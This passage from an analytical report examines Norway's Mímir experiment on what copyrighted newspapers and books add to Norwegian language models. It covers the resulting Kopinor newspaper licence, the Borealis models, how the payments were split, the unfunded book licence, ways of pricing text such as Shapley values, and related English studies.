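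The removal design would also answer a somewhat different question, because the value of a text depends on what else is in the collection. Among the subset models, adding all books raised the total by 13.3 points and adding newspapers raised it by 26.4, but adding both raised it by only 21.7. Books thus raised the total only when the model had no newspapers, at least while translation counts towards the total. A developer with access to everything would want to know how much the model loses without novels, which only the removal design measures directly.

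The fivefold computing requirement was for comparing the two strategies, and a smaller experiment would be feasible. De la Rosa and colleagues estimate that training one model from scratch takes about 50,000 GPU-hours, so removing newspapers, nonfiction and fiction in turn would take about 150,000, little more than half of what the project used for its 17 models.

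## Paying for the text: Norway's licences and evidence from other experiments

Some of the rights holders were the first to act on Mímir's results. De la Rosa and colleagues write that when the researchers told their partners what they had found, some rights holders demanded a new interpretation of the agreements on language technology. The project had planned to release the base dataset and the models trained on it, because it understood its agreements with the newspapers to allow this, but it then kept the exact models private.

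The demand was reasonable. These publishers had agreed to let their text be used for language technology before chatbots became a large business, and a state project had since measured how much newspapers could improve the models that chatbots use.

The project released two new models instead of the base models. It removed the disputed newspapers, about 1 billion words, and trained both models on the remaining text, one from scratch and the other starting from Mistral 7B. De la Rosa and colleagues say the new models perform on par with the originals, but they give no scores.

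This shows less about newspapers than it may seem to, because the new models still learned from plenty of journalism. The removed text was 2.5 per cent of base and under a third of its 3.3 billion words of newspapers. The publisher-controlled newspapers in extended are nine times as large, and nobody trained a model without any newspapers.

The result gives publishers good reason to negotiate together. A few can withdraw without making the model noticeably worse, so each has little bargaining power alone. If all of them withdrew, the library would lose a whole kind of text.

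### The newspaper agreement

Kopinor signed an agreement with the National Library on 19 December 2025 on behalf of 23 organisations. Kopinor's *Agreement on the use of copyright-protected material* cites Mímir as its basis but covers only part of what Mímir tested. It lets the library train language models on the text of Norwegian newspapers, but excludes books, magazines, the specialised press and all pictures and sound.

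The newspapers must be more than one year old, according to Kopinor. *Historisk KI-avtale gir norske journalister flere tusen på konto før jul* (Greger, 2026) reports that the library can so far use text up to the end of 2024. The newest articles are the most valuable to publishers, but Mímir did not test whether they are also the most useful for training a model.

The library pays 45 million kroner for 2026, and the sum then rises with consumer prices. Neither side can end the agreement by ordinary notice before 1 January 2028, so the payments should run for at least two years. Either side can end it earlier if the other seriously breaches it and doesn't fix the breach, or if important assumptions behind the agreement change.

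Several other terms determine what the money buys:

- The library may share its trained models free of charge, but not the newspaper text. A company that wants the text must make its own deal with the rights holders.
- Nobody may use the text to train specialised models that can deliver news services. According to Greger, there is an exception for services to which the media themselves supply content.
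- Rights holders can withdraw their works at any time, but only from future training. Models that the library has already shared stay in circulation, even if the whole agreement ends.
- If Kopinor gets official approval as a representative organisation, the library may also use newspaper text by people whom Kopinor doesn't represent. Norwegian law calls this an extended collective licence.

The library limited the right to withdraw text, which is consistent with the experience with the disputed newspapers. The text that remains after withdrawals must still be representative in volume, language, genre and period. If it isn't, the library can ask for new terms, including a lower price, or end the agreement at once.

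### Borealis and the warm-start problem

The library launched its first models trained on the licensed text on 10 August 2026. They belong to a series called Borealis and cover both written standards of Norwegian, Bokmål and Nynorsk. Digi.no's *Første språkmodeller trent på norske aviser* reports that the library used newspapers in both the main training and the fine-tuning. The models are freely available, according to *Ny språkmodell trent på innhold fra norske aviser lansert* (2026) from MBL, the newspaper publishers' association that negotiated the deal Kopinor signed.

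*Norge betalte for teksten, men grunnmodellen er Googles* (Nygård-Hansen, 2026) explains that the library built Borealis by training Google's open Gemma models further on Norwegian text, instead of starting from random parameters. At the launch, the library's IT director, Wilfred Østgulen, who also co-wrote the Mímir paper, said this was necessary if Norway was to have a chance.

This is a warm start, the condition in which Mímir found no clear benefit from protected text. The main gain came from models trained from scratch, which is not how the library now builds its models. So the experiment supports the newspaper agreement much less than the agreement's preamble suggests.

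Newspapers may still help Borealis. Mímir's warm start used an older model, Mistral 7B, and its tests included few questions about recent Norwegian events or institutions. Nygård-Hansen ran a Borealis model with 4 billion parameters on a laptop, and models that small hold fewer facts about Norway unless someone deliberately trains them on those facts. But newer models like Gemma have usually had more training than Mistral 7B, so if diminishing returns explain Mímir's result, newspapers could help them even less.

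Measuring how much the newspapers contribute would require further training two copies of the same Gemma model on Norwegian text for the same number of steps, one with the newspapers and one without. Digi.no reports that the models are meant to perform better in modern Norwegian, but gives no measurement of the newspapers' contribution. The library has the text and equipment for such a test, and both sides would find a result useful before the agreement comes up for renewal.

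The library built on Google's Gemma even though, according to the agreement's preamble, the global technology companies developed generative AI largely through unlawful use of copyrighted works. Under a later clause, the agreement doesn't affect any earlier training of the library's starting models. Norway has therefore paid for the text it added, but what Google used is still an open question.

### Who got the money

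In September 2026 Kopinor announced a record payout of 263 million kroner to Norwegian rights holders, including the 45 million for newspaper training, according to Digi.no's *Rekordutbetaling til norske forfattere og utgivere*. The newspapers' share was ready to be paid out by 18 November, according to MBL's *Nå skal språkmodell-millionene deles ut!* (2026).

Publishers keep half of the money, and the other half goes to the journalists who write. Photographers and video journalists get nothing, because the library trains only on text. The parties first set aside part of the journalists' half for freelancers and the news agency NTB, then divide the rest between the newspapers. The writers at each paper share equally. Greger reports that journalists typically receive 2,000 to 4,000 kroner each, and at most about 10,000. Writers at small local papers often get more than those at Aftenposten,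 a large national daily, because fewer writers share the money.

A journalist's share does not depend on how much their articles improved the model. Dag Idar Tryggestad, who leads the journalists' union, told Greger that a more individual division would need its own staff, and that spending millions from the pot on administration made no sense. Measuring each writer's effect would be even harder, because the Mímir project could barely distinguish the effects of whole categories of text, and no test could detect what one reporter added.

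### The book agreement without a budget

Kopinor and the library have also negotiated an agreement on books, but it can't take effect without state funding. The government's budget proposal for 2027, presented on 7 October 2026, included money for the second year of the newspaper agreement but none for books. A week later, the heads of Kopinor, the publishers' association and NFFO protested in Kopinor's *Halvgjort er ikke velgjort, Lubna!* (2026), addressed to the culture minister, Lubna Jaffery.

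In late November the governing Labour Party agreed with three other parties on changes to the budget. The party's *Enighet om budsjett* lists the most important changes, including cheaper dental care and more money for hospitals, but doesn't mention books. The changes could still include money for a book licence, since the smallest sum on the list is 300 million kroner and a licence would probably cost far less.

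The three organisations argue that a model needs both newspapers and books. Newspapers offer current language, politics and public debate, while books offer long coherent texts, complex reasoning, specialist knowledge and literary expression.

Mímir's total scores barely support this. Adding all the books to the newspapers lowered the total slightly, and adding only nonfiction left it almost unchanged. But these results depend on the newspaper model's doubtful translation score. Without it, books and newspapers together did clearly better than newspapers alone.

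The project could not have detected an advantage from training on long texts, even if there is one. De la Rosa and colleagues trained their models on pieces of at most 2,048 tokens, or about 1,300 words. An average newspaper document fits easily within that limit, but the average book in the collection is almost 30 times as long, and no piece could hold a whole chapter of ordinary length. None of the tests required following a long text either. The organisations' claim about long coherent texts is plausible, but testing it would require models that can take in much more text at once.

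The evidence on the claim about literary expression is similarly limited. Fiction lowered the total score, but the tests included no storytelling. The organisations' case is strongest for nonfiction, which clearly improved the models' Norwegian.

### From a score to a price

The ministry wanted to know whether there were grounds for paying. A measured gain is relevant to that question but does not settle how much to pay. Pernille Børset, who heads MBL's legal department, told Greger that it had not been easy to find a clear level of payment because nobody had done this before.

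One difficulty is that the gain from a text depends on what the model already has. Newspapers added 26.4 points to base on their own, but only 8.3 to a model that also had the books. Books added 13.3 points on their own and took away 4.7 when the newspapers were already there. A standard way to divide a joint gain is the Shapley value, from game theory, which averages each party's contribution over every order in which the parties could have joined. With two parties the calculation is short:

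newspapers = (26.4 + 8.3) / 2 = 17.4 points

books = (13.3 − 4.7) / 2 = 4.3 points

The two shares add up to the 21.7 points that books and newspapers gained together. By this rule, books would be worth about a quarter as much as newspapers. Without translation, however, newspapers get 11.0 points and books get 12.2, making books worth slightly more.

Suppose that 45 million kroner is the right price for newspapers. The price of the books then depends almost entirely on the rule:

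| Rule | Price of all books, kroner per year |
|---|---:|
| Share of the gain in all nine skills | 11 million |
| Share of the gain without translation | 50 million |
| Same price per word as newspapers | 91 million |

The last line uses the word counts in Mímir's collections, 18.1 billion for books and 9.0 billion for newspapers, so the newspaper price is half an øre per word. The figures from the three rules are illustrations, not estimates of what the negotiated agreement would cost. They differ by a factor of eight, although all three rules start from the same experiment and newspaper price.

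Paying by score would also produce absurd results for some authors. Novelists would owe the state money, because the fiction model scored 5.8 points below the base model.

Even a perfect measurement of what a model gains from a text would only help to set the most that a buyer should pay. The least that a seller should accept depends on losses that language tests don't measure, for instance if readers get their news from a chatbot and cancel their subscriptions. The newspaper agreement deals with this risk by banning competing news services, and publishers would presumably have asked for much more than 45 million without the ban.

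The buyer's side is also unusual, because the library gives its models away. There is no revenue to share, and the benefit goes to the municipalities, hospitals and companies that use the models. A gain of 6 per cent on a set of tests could be worth a great deal to them, or nothing if they use a better foreign model. The government has in effect made a political judgement about what Norwegian models are worth to the country, and Mímir could only partly inform it.

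### What models can do without protected text

Other researchers have studied how much models need such text, mostly in English.

Many websites tell AI companies' crawlers to stay away, usually in a file called robots.txt. Fan, Sabolčec, Ansaripour and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, measured how obeying these opt-outs affects a model's performance. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on web text with and without the sites that had opted out by January 2025, both from scratch and by further training models that had seen only permitted text. Leaving out these sites made almost no difference to general knowledge, but leaving out the major publishers lowered performance in specialised fields such as biomedicine.

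This result is closer to Mímir's gain when training from scratch than the headline figures suggest. Mímir's extended model beat the base model by only 2.3 points in world knowledge, and most of its gain came from sentiment analysis, Norwegian language and summarisation. In both experiments, publishers' text helped mainly in a few areas. The texts also differed, since Fan and colleagues removed web pages, while Mímir added books and newspapers that were largely not on the open web.

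For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester, Raffel and colleagues (2025) gathered eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources, including research papers, code, old books and transcripts. They trained two models with 7 billion parameters, the same size as Mímir's, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. The models were competitive with Llama 1 and Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023 and trained on unlicensed text with a similar amount of computation.

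A developer can therefore build a decent English model without asking publishers for anything. But this was not a controlled comparison like Mímir's, because the Llama models differed from the new ones in more than their data. Nobody added protected text to the Common Pile and retrained the models, so the experiment can't show how much better they would have been with it.

By contrast, Jia and Nagaraj's *Cloze Encounters*, which tested 12,916 books, found that models filled in missing names better for those in the pirated collection Books3. Popular books might do well on such a test for other reasons, so Jia and Nagaraj used patterns in the publication years of the Books3 titles to separate the effect of inclusion from that of popularity. The effect of inclusion was larger for less popular books, probably because famous books are quoted and discussed across the web.

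Nearly all Norwegian books are obscure by world standards, so a model is unlikely to learn their content unless it trains on the books themselves. Mímir's quizzes may have missed what the nonfiction model learned from its books. A test like Jia and Nagaraj's, using passages from the books in the extended dataset, would have been a better way to find out, though it would measure knowledge of particular books rather than whether a model had become more useful in general.

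The English results may not carry over to Norwegian, mainly because English has so much more open text. At about seven bytes per word, base would be roughly 0.3 terabytes, less than a twentieth of the Common Pile, and part of it is in other languages. If the developer of an English model leaves out one publisher, thousands of other sites cover the same facts in similar prose. Norwegian has few publishers and few substitutes for them, so leaving publishers out could remove most of the edited text in the language.

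In Mímir, protected text did not keep its value for the Norwegian language skill after a warm start. The warm-started model trained on base scored 49.5 in that skill, and the one trained on extended scored 48.5. This may be surprising, because a model can borrow facts and reasoning, for example, from English, but it has to learn Norwegian commas and idioms from Norwegian text.
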